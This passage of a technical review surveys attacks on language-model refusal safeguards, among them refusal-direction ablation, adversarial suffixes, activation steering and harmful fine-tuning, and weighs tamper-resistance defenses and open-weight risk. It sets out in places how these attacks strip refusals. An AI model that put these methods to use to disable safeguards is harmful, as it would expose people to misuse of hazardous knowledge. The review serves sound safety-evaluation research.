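| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% | Not tested |

On Llama-2 7B, the same attack succeeded on 22.6% of requests with the system prompt and 79.9% without it. A tester who followed the benchmark's rules would have greatly underestimated what someone with the weights could do. Llama-2's default prompt includes instructions to avoid harmful content, but the wording explains only part of the effect. Adding the same prompt to the edited Qwen 7B lowered the attack's success rate only from 79.2% to 75.5%.

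The table also shows that an attack on a model's internals can be weaker than a prompt attack. With the system prompt in place, GCG did better than removal on all three Llama-2 models. GCG had the advantage of fitting a separate suffix to each request, while removal used one edit for all of them. The researchers did not run GCG without the system prompt, so the 79.9% doesn't show that removal is stronger in general.

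### How a suffix can suppress the same direction

At least one prompt attack also weakens the refusal direction in a model's activations. Arditi and colleagues found an adversarial suffix that worked on many requests to Qwen 1.8B, then measured how closely the model's activations aligned with the refusal direction on 128 harmful requests. The alignment was high for the requests alone and stayed high with random text of the same length appended, but the adversarial suffix reduced it almost to the level of harmless requests.

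Arditi and colleagues traced much of the suffix's effect to attention. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the harmful request. When the suffix was added, they attended mostly to the suffix and wrote much less along the refusal direction. This fits Ball and colleagues' finding that suffixes transfer better if they push activations further from a refusal direction. But Arditi and colleagues studied only one suffix on one small model, and they had trouble finding others that worked across requests.

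### Whether there is only one direction

The experiments support the claim that removing one direction is enough to stop most refusals in the models tested. The word "single" in the paper's title could also mean that refusal has only one direction inside the model, but the experiments don't establish this, because a search for one effective vector would not reveal whether others exist.

*SOM Directions are Better than One* (Piras, Mura et al., 2025) uses a clustering method to place 16 points among the activations for harmful requests. Subtracting the average harmless activation from each point gives 16 candidate directions. An automated search then selects two to seven of them to remove. The table shows success rates on HarmBench with default system prompts.

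| Model | One direction | Several directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 15.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.9% | 96.3% |
| Qwen 7B | 81.1% | 88.1% |
| Mistral 7B with Circuit Breakers | 5.0% | 25.8% |

Removing several directions worked better than removing one on every model, and it partly broke a defense that had withstood both GCG and the removal of one direction. Some of the improvement may come from the search, which tried up to 512 combinations and used a judge to score the answers, while the single direction received no comparable tuning. Piras and colleagues also could not reproduce the 22.6% success rate that Arditi and colleagues reported for removing one direction from Llama-2 7B. They got 0%, so the result evidently depends on how the tester estimates the direction.

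Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether models refuse different requests in the same way. They calculated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of request, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, incomplete questions and tasks the model can't perform. They then compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions were related but clearly distinct.

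Adding any of these directions had a similar effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals. Some directions made the model cite safety or the law, while others made it say that it was confused or had no body. However, the main results come from steering so strong that most directions made the model refuse nearly every request, which would hide differences in how selective the directions were.

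The results of removal were less uniform. Removing the direction for general safety refusals reversed only 14.1% of Llama-3 8B's refusals in a mixed test set, and 1.8% of Gemma 2's. Removing a single direction calculated from requests in all 11 categories reversed 69.5% and 81.1%, respectively. A tester who estimates the direction from a narrow set of requests may therefore find the model robust, even though removing a direction estimated from a broader set reverses most refusals. Joad and colleagues conclude that the categories share a common component but also have their own features. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

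### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, so it has more opportunities to decide whether to refuse. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that the chain of thought influenced this decision in all four open models they studied. In some distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs, one opening sentence could lead to consistent refusal while another with almost the same meaning led to consistent compliance.

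Removing a refusal direction made all four models more likely to comply with harmful requests, but it worked less reliably than on ordinary chat models. It also typically reduced the models' abilities, lowering their scores on harmless reasoning tasks by 5% to 30% of their original value.

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the activations from that of the reasoning text. They used a distilled version of Llama 8B that refused all 100 of their test requests, and steered it by subtracting a multiple of the refusal direction rather than removing the direction.

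| Reasoning text | Steering during the answer | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, kept fixed | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Newly written under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Written under steering, then reused | No | 48% |

The original reasoning helped the model keep refusing, while reasoning it wrote under steering made it more likely to comply. A tester who changed the activations but kept the original reasoning would have measured 39% compliance and missed most of what the attack could do.

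Results on other reasoning models vary widely. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), removing one direction from Qwen3-14B gave an attack success rate of 91%. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that removing the usual direction from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, reversed only 4% of refusals while keeping the answers coherent. Removing a direction averaged over the reasoning text eliminated 88% of refusals, but only by making the model incoherent. Yamaguchi and colleagues, however, got GPT-OSS-20B to comply more often. The two studies used different requests and scoring, and both results could occur if the attack produces a few useful answers among many broken ones.

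### Recent large models

Young compared older and newer releases from the same developers to test whether newer models better resist the removal of refusal. The attacks included several methods that find and remove directions, and arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), which doesn't estimate a direction. ARA optimizes changes to the weight matrices so that their outputs for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones. The table shows the share of 972 harmful requests that four newer models still refused.

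| Model | Before any attack | Difference of averages | Best direction-based method | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 74.3% | 14.0% | 40.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.3% | 90.1% | 40.4% | 0.6% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.1% | 68.3% | 41.7% | 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.6% | 28.5% | 4.0% | 4.2% |

No single attack was the most effective on every model. The simplest attack had no effect on Gemma 4, while ARA removed nearly all its refusals. On Qwen3.8, ARA left far more refusals than the best direction-based method. Newer models were not consistently harder to attack. OLMo 2 still refused 3.6% of the requests after the best direction-based attack and its successor refused 41.7%, but after ARA, Gemma 2 still refused 26.6% and Gemma 4 only 0.6%.

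Part of the apparent resistance comes from the models' architecture. Gemma 4 and Olmo 3.1 normalize and rescale each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the simple weight edit does not fully remove the direction. In the toy example, the edited layer produced (0.4, −0.3, 2), which has no component along r. If the model doubles the first number, the output becomes (0.8, −0.3, 2), which has a component of 0.24 along r. When Young corrected one method for this rescaling, Gemma 4's refusals fell by 19.9 points, but its average score on ability tests also fell by 21.4 points.

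The remaining refusals also reflect the limits of Young's search. Each attack had 100 trials and a limit on how much it could change the model's behavior on harmless requests. The main comparison used one run per attack and model, and repeated runs on two smaller models had a standard deviation of about 9 points. Other people had already published edited versions of some of these models, and a few refused much less than Young's. One version of Qwen3.8 refused 1.4% of the requests, compared with 14.0% for Young's best. The lower figure is closer to the worst case when an attacker has the weights.

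### Defenses against removal

If a model's refusals depend mostly on one direction, a developer could try to spread refusal across many dimensions. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) describes doing this by fine-tuning models on extended refusals. Removing the direction lowered refusal rates by 70 to 80 percentage points in ordinary models but by at most 9.1 points in the defended ones, which still refused more than 90% of requests. The attack also damaged the defended models more, and none of them remained fully coherent, which may discourage an attacker who wants a useful model.

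Other defenses make the direction harder to find. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) replaces the activations that cause refusal with random substitutes, then adjusts the matrices that take them as input to preserve the original model's behavior. This improved refusal scores after an attack by 2.16 points on Llama-3-8B and 14.70 points on Gemma-2-9B, with a greater loss of ability on Gemma.

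Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to make harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction. Their training reduces

separability = (difference between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances)

where both the averages and the variances describe activations along that direction. If harmful requests average 10, harmless ones average 2 and each group has a variance of 4, the separability is 64/8 = 8. Moving the averages to 6.5 and 5.5 reduces it to 1/8. The attacker's estimate then contains little information about refusal. Other parts of the training preserve the model's normal refusals and answers, so the model has to tell the requests apart in some other way.

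Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP and six earlier defenses against five attacks on eight models. The table gives some of their results for Qwen2.5-7B. Harm is a classifier's score from 0 to 1, and coherence is the share of responses that are well-formed text.

| Defense | Harm after removing one direction | Harm after an automated search | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 99% |
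| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 100% |
| Refusal aliases | 0.04 | 0.05 | 54% |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 98% |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.61 | 0.86 | 87% |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 99% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.80 | 0.91 | 99% |

Refusal aliases had the lowest harm scores and would have ranked first in a test that measured only harm, but nearly half of the responses from the model with this defense were malformed. ReFAT and ART train models to keep refusing after an attacker removes the refusal direction. Young cites an earlier result in which ReFAT cut attack success on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%, but it barely helped in this comparison. Brugere and colleagues used each defense's published settings, which may not suit every model. When they tuned five of the defenses on Qwen2.5-7B, most scores improved, though INSEP stayed ahead.

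INSEP's results come from its developers, whose test attackers estimated the refusal direction from requests that largely overlapped with INSEP's training data. The developers did not test an attacker who optimizes a new direction on the defended model, or one who fine-tunes the model. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks and broke defenses whose reported attack success rates were near zero, so INSEP's low harm scores are an early result and do not bound what an attacker could do.

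### Refusal, knowledge and competence

If removing the refusal direction stops a model's refusals and leaves its other abilities largely intact, refusal is separable from those abilities in that model. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about hazardous knowledge. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with and without answer options. The model often refused the open questions but almost never refused the multiple-choice ones. Its multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions it usually refused in open form as on those it never refused.

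The activations differed in a similar way. For questions that the model usually refused, their cosine similarity to the refusal direction was about 0.11 to 0.12 when the questions were open-ended and 0.035 to 0.038 when they were multiple-choice, close to the 0.03 for harmless text. Removing the direction barely changed which options the model chose, so the direction apparently carried little of the knowledge needed to answer. The evidence for a second model, Qwen3-8B, was much weaker.

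Removing the refusal direction alters every layer and token position, so it does not show that a user could get the same answers by typing a prompt. The suffix on Qwen 1.8B did suppress the direction with text alone, but that is only one case.

A model that complies does not necessarily give competent answers. After its refusal direction was removed, Gemma 7B responded to a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe based on baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, which is essentially a bath bomb. Young cites a more systematic test in which removing one direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

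## Whether failures inside a model predict failures under prompts

Customers of a closed model can send it text but can't change its activations or weights. A developer who tests such a model by tampering with it therefore needs evidence that the results are relevant to prompt attacks. They would be relevant if the models that tampering breaks most easily were also the ones that prompts break most easily. They would also be relevant if prompts rarely did more damage than tampering, because the tests would then give a conservative estimate of the model's safety.

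A test can give a conservative estimate of how often prompts will succeed without showing which models are more vulnerable to them. Suppose tampering succeeds on 90% of requests to each of three models, while prompts succeed on 5%, 30% and 70%. The tampering rate is higher than the prompt rate for every model, but it is the same for all three.

### Tampering and prompts on 65 models

Che and colleagues tested both possibilities on models that had unlearned hazardous biology. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model during each method's training. They also included a published model from another group, for a total of 65. They measured an attack's success by how much it raised a model's score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology.

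Five of the attacks used prompts. GCG and AutoPrompt used gradients to search for prompts, BEAST searched for text with low perplexity, an adapted version of PAIR had a language model write suffixes, and the researchers wrote one prompt by hand. The six tampering attacks were embedding attacks, latent perturbations, pruning and three kinds of fine-tuning. Pruning set the least important 15% of the weights to zero. One kind of fine-tuning, which the paper calls benign, used Wikipedia text. The other two used biology papers, with one adjusting all the weights and the other, LoRA, training small extra matrices.

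To compare the unlearning methods, the researchers calculated

unlearning score = (fall in biology score − fall in general ability) / (largest possible fall in biology score)

where the largest possible fall is the one that would leave the model guessing. If unlearning lowers the biology score from 70% to 30% and general ability by 4 points, and guessing would score 25%, the unlearning score is (40 − 4)/45 = 0.8. The table gives biology scores for the version of each model with the highest unlearning score.

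| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

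Tampering raised the score by more than 30 points for every method except TAR, which trains a model to withstand fine-tuning. The TAR model's writing was often not fluent, so its resistance has little practical value. A single training step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

The stronger of the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. This supports using fine-tuning as a conservative estimate of what prompt attacks can achieve, at least for the five tested. It doesn't show that fine-tuning can rank models by how well they resist prompts. In the table, RMU resisted tampering better than representation rerouting did (57% against 66%) but resisted prompts less well (34% against 28%).

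Results from embedding attacks, latent perturbations, pruning and benign fine-tuning all correlated with results from prompt attacks across the 65 models. These four do not include the two attacks that gave the conservative estimate. Che and colleagues caution that the models are not independent data points, so the very low p-values for these correlations are not formal evidence. Each method supplied eight versions from one training run, so the number of independent comparisons may be closer to eight than to 65.

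The researchers also applied principal component analysis, which looks for patterns that account for most of the variation, to the results of 11 attacks on 65 models. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation, which they take as a sign that different attacks exploit models through related mechanisms. Some of this overlap was to be expected. If all eight versions from each method had behaved identically, seven patterns would have accounted for all the variation. The prompt attacks also correlated strongly with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97, so five of the 11 attacks provided much the same information. The largest pattern separated fine-tuning on biology papers from all the other attacks, which is hard to reconcile with a single scale of robustness that runs from prompts to fine-tuning.

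### Attacks that the testers had not seen

To represent prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet, Che and colleagues used a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Only the co-authors who worked with the institute knew how the attack worked. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations were weaker than before, and only those for pruning and benign fine-tuning remained clear.

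This result weakens the argument that latent attacks reveal hidden prompt failures. Embedding attacks and latent perturbations, which search for a harmful result, lost most of their predictive value when the prompt attack was unfamiliar. Pruning and training on Wikipedia, which don't search for anything, kept theirs. Perhaps they predict well because they measure how easily any disturbance undoes the unlearning. They were also the best predictors when the researchers changed the questions and used the institute's own biology evaluation, while the other tampering attacks predicted those results only weakly.

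Che and colleagues then asked whether tampering attacks provide information that prompt attacks do not. They used linear regression to predict the worst result of any prompt attack on a model from the results of a few other attacks, and tested each regression on an unlearning method left out of the fitting. With four predictors, allowing tampering attacks among them raised the measure of predictive accuracy from 0.77 to 0.83. This measure is given as r, a correlation, in the main text, but the appendix describes the comparison in terms of R², the share of variation that the predictions account for.

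The comparison favored tampering because it set the best combination of prompt attacks against the best combination of attacks of any kind. With one prompt attack held out, the other five allow only five combinations of four. Adding six tampering attacks raises that to 330, so some of the improvement could have come from having more combinations to choose from. The researchers suspect that the experiment understates the value of tampering, because GCG and AutoPrompt, the two strongest prompt attacks, correlate at 0.88, and a future attack may resemble neither. Tampering did not consistently improve predictions of the average prompt attack.

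### Refusal-trained models and other base models

The 65 models were meant to lack knowledge, whereas most safeguards in chat models are meant to make the model refuse. Che and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on nine published variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything. They found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and the success of their five prompt attacks. A sample of nine models could hardly settle the question, because a correlation would have to reach about 0.67 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

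Fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks on every model except the one trained to comply. It did not generally beat Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs and the strongest prompt attack in the study. Tampering success correlated with Cascade's success but did not give a conservative estimate of it. All the tampering attacks were tested on single requests, so a fairer comparison would combine tampering with a longer conversation.

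All the models in both experiments descend from one pretraining run. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) show why this matters in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 models, three pretrained on each of 25 datasets. The three models for each dataset differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, which produced 150 models with a billion parameters each. They sent 3,212 jailbreak prompts to every model, sampled 20 answers to each prompt, and compared which prompts got past each model's refusals.

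| What two models shared | Correlation between the prompts that worked |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, in separate pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither data nor pretraining run | 0.779 |

In 67% of model pairs that shared a pretraining run, the same attack template, out of 91, worked best on both models. This was true of only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data. Two models can therefore share weaknesses because they started from the same pretrained weights.

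Chang and colleagues did not test tampering, and their models were much smaller than Llama-3-8B. Che and colleagues' models also differed more from one another than two copies with reshuffled safety training do. Even so, a relationship between failures under tampering and failures under prompts among models derived from a single model may partly reflect weaknesses particular to that model. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on models from many separate pretraining runs.

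### Why a steered state matches no prompt

Correlations don't show whether a prompt could ever do to a model what an internal attack does. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) examines this question for activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations at every token position. It proves that prompts almost surely cannot produce the activations that steering creates. The function from prompts to activations is therefore almost surely not surjective, meaning that it doesn't reach every point in its target space.

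To prove this, the researchers take any two prompts, A and B, and define

g(Θ) = ‖activation on B − steered activation on A‖²

where Θ stands for the model's weights. The function g is zero only when the steered state on A exactly matches the natural state on B. The proof then has four steps:

1. The function g is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals its Taylor series. This holds for models built from smooth functions.
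2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.
3. There is at least one choice of weights for which g is above zero. The researchers construct such weights. In the simplest case, they switch off every layer, so that activations are just embeddings, and choose embeddings that keep the two sides apart.
4. Weights drawn at random therefore give an exact match with probability zero. There are only countably many prompts, so the probability remains zero when all pairs are considered together.

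A toy version has two weights, a and b, and g = (a − 2b)². Here g is zero only on the line a = 2b, and a point drawn at random from a square has probability zero of landing exactly on that line.

The weights of a real model come from training, so the proof also relies on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). That paper proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations, and that a finite amount of training preserves this property. Mishra and colleagues extend the argument to steering with a random vector and with the difference between two averages, which is how researchers usually find the refusal direction. They also prove that if a vector is chosen to force a match at one token, the two states almost surely differ at the next.

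The theorem covers adding a fixed vector. Removing the refusal direction subtracts a different amount from each activation, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, although an exact match seems to require a similar coincidence.

The proof also assumes unlimited numerical precision, whereas computers round numbers. In practice, rounding seems to matter only when it is severe. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* reports no matching activations among more than 343 billion pairs of prompts per model, and none in models whose weights had been rounded to four or eight bits. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found some matches after rounding the activations themselves to four bits, but none at eight bits.

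Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that standard transformers can produce any output if someone can choose the input vectors freely. Each part of the model computes a correction from a normalized copy of its input, then adds it to the original input. Normalization limits the size of the correction, and a fixed-point theorem then guarantees that every output has some input that produces it. The researchers found input vectors that made GPT-2's last layer produce a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published years after the model. They note that their theorems do not directly apply to prompts. An embedding attack without a size limit can thus succeed in principle on any such model, so its success is weak evidence of how the model responds to text.

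### Searches for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also searched for prompts that would reproduce steered states in three chat models with about a billion parameters or fewer. They used two steering vectors, one that suppresses refusal and one that gives the model an "evil" persona, with ten test prompts for each.

The first search used SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. SipIt tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one produces the recorded activation, then fixes that token and moves to the next position. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000, this takes at most a million checks. SipIt recovered the prompts from natural activations, but on steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

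When the researchers instead chose the closest token at each position, they usually recovered the original request, and the model gave it an ordinary answer or refusal. The steered state was therefore closer to the original request than to the alternatives SipIt tried. But SipIt searches only prompts of the same length as the original, and jailbreaks are usually longer than the plain request.

The second search allowed longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of a model complying with harmful requests before the test request. With 32 or 64 examples, the smallest Llama model often stopped refusing, as it did under steering. However, its activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples and moved further away as the number of examples grew.

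In a third experiment, a model was asked to copy out a harmful answer that it had earlier written under steering. It did so word for word, but its activations didn't match the steered ones. The model added no information, because the prompt contained the answer. Still, the experiment shows that a model can produce the same text from a different internal state.

Mishra and colleagues prove that no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering. They write at one point that no real prompt exhibits steered behavior, but the theorem doesn't rule out a prompt that elicits the harmful instructions an attacker wants through different activations.

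### Near matches

Near matches can still occur when exact matches have probability zero. In the toy version, if a and b are random numbers between 0 and 1, the probability that a exactly equals 2b is zero, but the two are within 0.01 of each other about 1% of the time. Mishra and colleagues leave the distance between steered and natural states to future work. That distance matters only if a small difference in activations changes what the model does.

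Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that small differences between activations often don't matter. They gradually rotated an activation while keeping its length constant, passed it through several layers at each angle, and measured how quickly the output changed. The output changed slowly around activations produced by real text, so the layers drew nearby states closer together. The researchers call these regions basins. A barrier where the output changed quickly usually separated the activations for two different pieces of text. Artificial activations grew or shrank abnormally at first but behaved more like natural ones after further layers.

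The researchers found two basins along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct, one for compliant answers and one for refusals. They asked the model why the sky is blue and moved the activation of the first token of its answer into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the activations of later tokens tended to fall into the refusal basin too, although the researchers had not directly changed them.

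If later layers pull a steered state and a natural state into the same basin, the model may respond the same way to both, even though the states never match. The theorem would then be true but have little practical effect. However, Finlayson and colleagues describe their work as largely exploratory, and their refusal experiment made a model refuse a harmless question. A jailbreak has to do the opposite and make a model comply with a harmful request, and they did not look for a prompt that does this.

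Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, approached the question from the other side by training steering to imitate a prompt. They gave a model an instruction, such as one to flatter the user, and recorded how it shifted the activations at each token of the answer. The instruction shifted some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method reads the activation at each token to decide how strongly to steer there. They measured its accuracy with

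relative error = ‖prompt's shift − steering's shift‖ / ‖prompt's shift‖

Suppose a prompt shifts an activation by (3, 4). Steering that shifts it by (3, 1) has a relative error of 3/5 = 0.6. A shift of (3, −2) has a relative error of 6/5 = 1.2, which is worse than the error of 1 from not steering.

For flattery in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the best version of the method steered at every layer. From layer 10 onward, it produced activations closer to the prompt's than paraphrases of that prompt did. Ordinary steering at a single layer had an error above 1 at that layer, but the error fell below 1 in later layers, which fits the idea that later layers partly correct an unnatural state.

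A steered state can therefore be very close to one that a prompt produces, even if the two never match exactly. But Heyman and Vandeputte built steering to fit a prompt they already had, while a tester who finds a failure by steering still needs to find a prompt that fits it. Their method also couldn't imitate some instructions about answer format, and they didn't study jailbreaks.

### Different routes to the same answer

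Even if no prompt comes close to a steered state, some prompt might still get the same harmful answer. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) finds that jailbreak prompts make a model's activations less similar to the refusal direction, and concludes that removing this direction can simulate the worst effect of a jailbreak. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) uses the same drop in similarity to detect attacks.

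*HARC* (2026) measures one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal inside a model, and finds that three kinds of jailbreak affect them differently. DAN, a role-play prompt, suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. CodeAttack, which disguises a request as code, suppressed both. PAIR's prompts reversed the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal remained active. Removing the refusal direction resembles DAN much more than PAIR, so a model that withstood removal could still be vulnerable to prompts that make a harmful request look harmless.

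Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, tried to reproduce the internal effect of steering through text. They used GCG to search for suffixes that suppress the refusal direction, instead of its usual target of a compliant opening. Suffixes that suppressed the direction across all layers and positions worked better than those aimed at a single point. Smaller models remained vulnerable, but larger ones resisted within the researchers' limited computing budget. Text can therefore reproduce part of steering's effect in some models, but a short search may not find the right text in others.

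Mishra and colleagues compared steering against a simple attack that forces the model to begin its answer with "Here". This attack works only if the interface lets the user write the start of the reply. The table shows the share of 572 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Model | No attack | Forced opening | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 49.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
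| Gemma-3-1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

The last row shows that a model can fail almost completely under steering and still resist a particular prompt attack, but not that it resists all prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues, who developed this kind of latent training, broke their own Llama 3 model with a prompt they wrote by hand. The other six rows are consistent with the view that failures under steering do predict failures under prompts, since both attacks worked on nearly every request to most of these models. All the rates come from checking responses for refusal phrases, which probably explains some of the high rates without an attack.

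Steering success rates ranged from 91% to 100% across the seven models, while success rates with the forced opening ranged from 0% to 99.7%. The model with latent training had the lowest success rate under steering, 91%, but a tester who saw only that figure would not have known that the forced opening never worked on it.

### Which inference survives

Making a model give a harmful answer by steering it does not show that any prompt would do the same. A prompt might have a similar effect, as the suffix that Arditi and colleagues found for Qwen 1.8B did, but the tester has to find it. For a closed model, the steering result is a reason to search for such a prompt, but the tester needs a working prompt as evidence that the model fails under prompting.

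Failures inside a model predict failures under prompts only to a limited extent. Among versions of the same model, those that most easily recover unlearned knowledge after pruning or light fine-tuning deserve more testing with prompts. The evidence doesn't support comparing models from different developers this way, and for refusal training it's too limited to compare even versions of the same model.

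The conservative estimate has better support, but only for fine-tuning. It held for unlearned knowledge on 60 of 65 models against an unfamiliar attack, but did not generally hold for refusal against a multi-turn attack. It is also very loose. Tampering brought the best version from every unlearning method except TAR to within 13 points of the original model's 70%. A developer could have made nearly the same estimate without running any attack by assuming that unlearning had removed nothing. Fine-tuning will give a more useful estimate once a model can withstand it and still write well.

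## What the results mean for public and for private weights

For a closed model, fine-tuning can serve as a conservative estimate of what prompts might achieve. When the weights are public, the same test measures a threat directly, because an attacker can download the model and fine-tune it.

### When anyone can download the model

Users can switch off any filter that comes with an open model, and nobody can monitor or recall the copies, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o too flattering in April 2025, the company restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same for users' copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

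Many attackers don't need to tamper with a model themselves, because others share edited copies, as Young found for several recent models. Hardware is still an obstacle, since running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the open-model developer Z.AI helped write, calls for stricter capability limits on open releases because no filter or account check can reduce the risk after release.

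*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that a worst-case assessment of an open model has to include malicious fine-tuning. It adds that researchers don't yet know how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

### Cost, lasting effect and damage

An attacker with the weights can choose the attack that best suits the purpose. The table compares the main options.

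| Attack | Work required | How long it lasts | Damage to other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | Hundreds of model runs per search step | Only for prompts that include it | None to the model itself, though answers may be worse |
| Embedding attack | A gradient search, much cheaper than one over tokens | Only while the attacker supplies the vectors | None to the model itself, though answers may be worse |
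| Refusal ablation (removing the refusal direction) | Averages over a few hundred requests, then one edit | Permanent | Usually small in ordinary chat models, larger in some reasoning models |
| Fine-tuning | Example data and repeated training steps | Permanent | Small to severe, depending on the data and settings |

Ablation is usually the lasting change that takes the least compute, but it can only release knowledge already in the model. Fine-tuning can also add new knowledge. This makes it a stronger attack but complicates tests of unlearning, because a higher score afterwards may reflect new knowledge instead of recovered knowledge.

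### Measuring a model without its safeguards

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measure how much a model's safeguards hold back. They estimate

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions × rate of compliance with dangerous requests

and define the safety gap as the increase in this number when they remove the safeguards. Suppose a small model answers 55% of the questions correctly and a large one 85%, and both comply with 4% of dangerous requests before tampering and 90% after it. The small model goes from 0.02 to 0.50 and the large one from 0.03 to 0.77. A tester who left the safeguards in place would see almost no difference between the two.

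The researchers found this pattern in Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while tampered versions complied with up to 95%. Accuracy barely changed, so the safeguards had suppressed answers without removing knowledge. Fine-tuning on just 51 harmful examples removed refusals, but it typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, whereas ablation left quality almost unchanged.

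The product is a rough measure because it uses a model's accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions in place of its accuracy on dangerous open-ended requests. Guessing also raises the product, so a model that complied with every request but guessed every answer would score 0.25 on questions with four options.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) searched harder for the worst case, running nine tampering attacks on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters and trying 40 settings for each combination of attack and model. A judge scored responses from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly they complied with harmful requests. An attack counted only if it lowered the model's score on a general-ability test by no more than 10% of its original value. Without this limit, the search could favor attacks that badly damage the model's general ability. When the researchers maximized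 harmfulness alone, Qwen3-8B's ability score fell from 59% to 18%.

Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 within the limit. The strongest attack on most models was a form of "jailbreak-tuning", fine-tuning on harmful examples that include jailbreak prompts. It averaged 0.84, against 0.82 for ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. The embedding attack had a milder effect on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In smaller experiments, one fine-tuning attack reached 0.93 on a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters and 0.83 on the 8-billion-parameter version, which suggests that larger models are no better protected. The study did not include ablation, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning is a stronger attack than ablation.

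### Defenses that anticipate only fine-tuning

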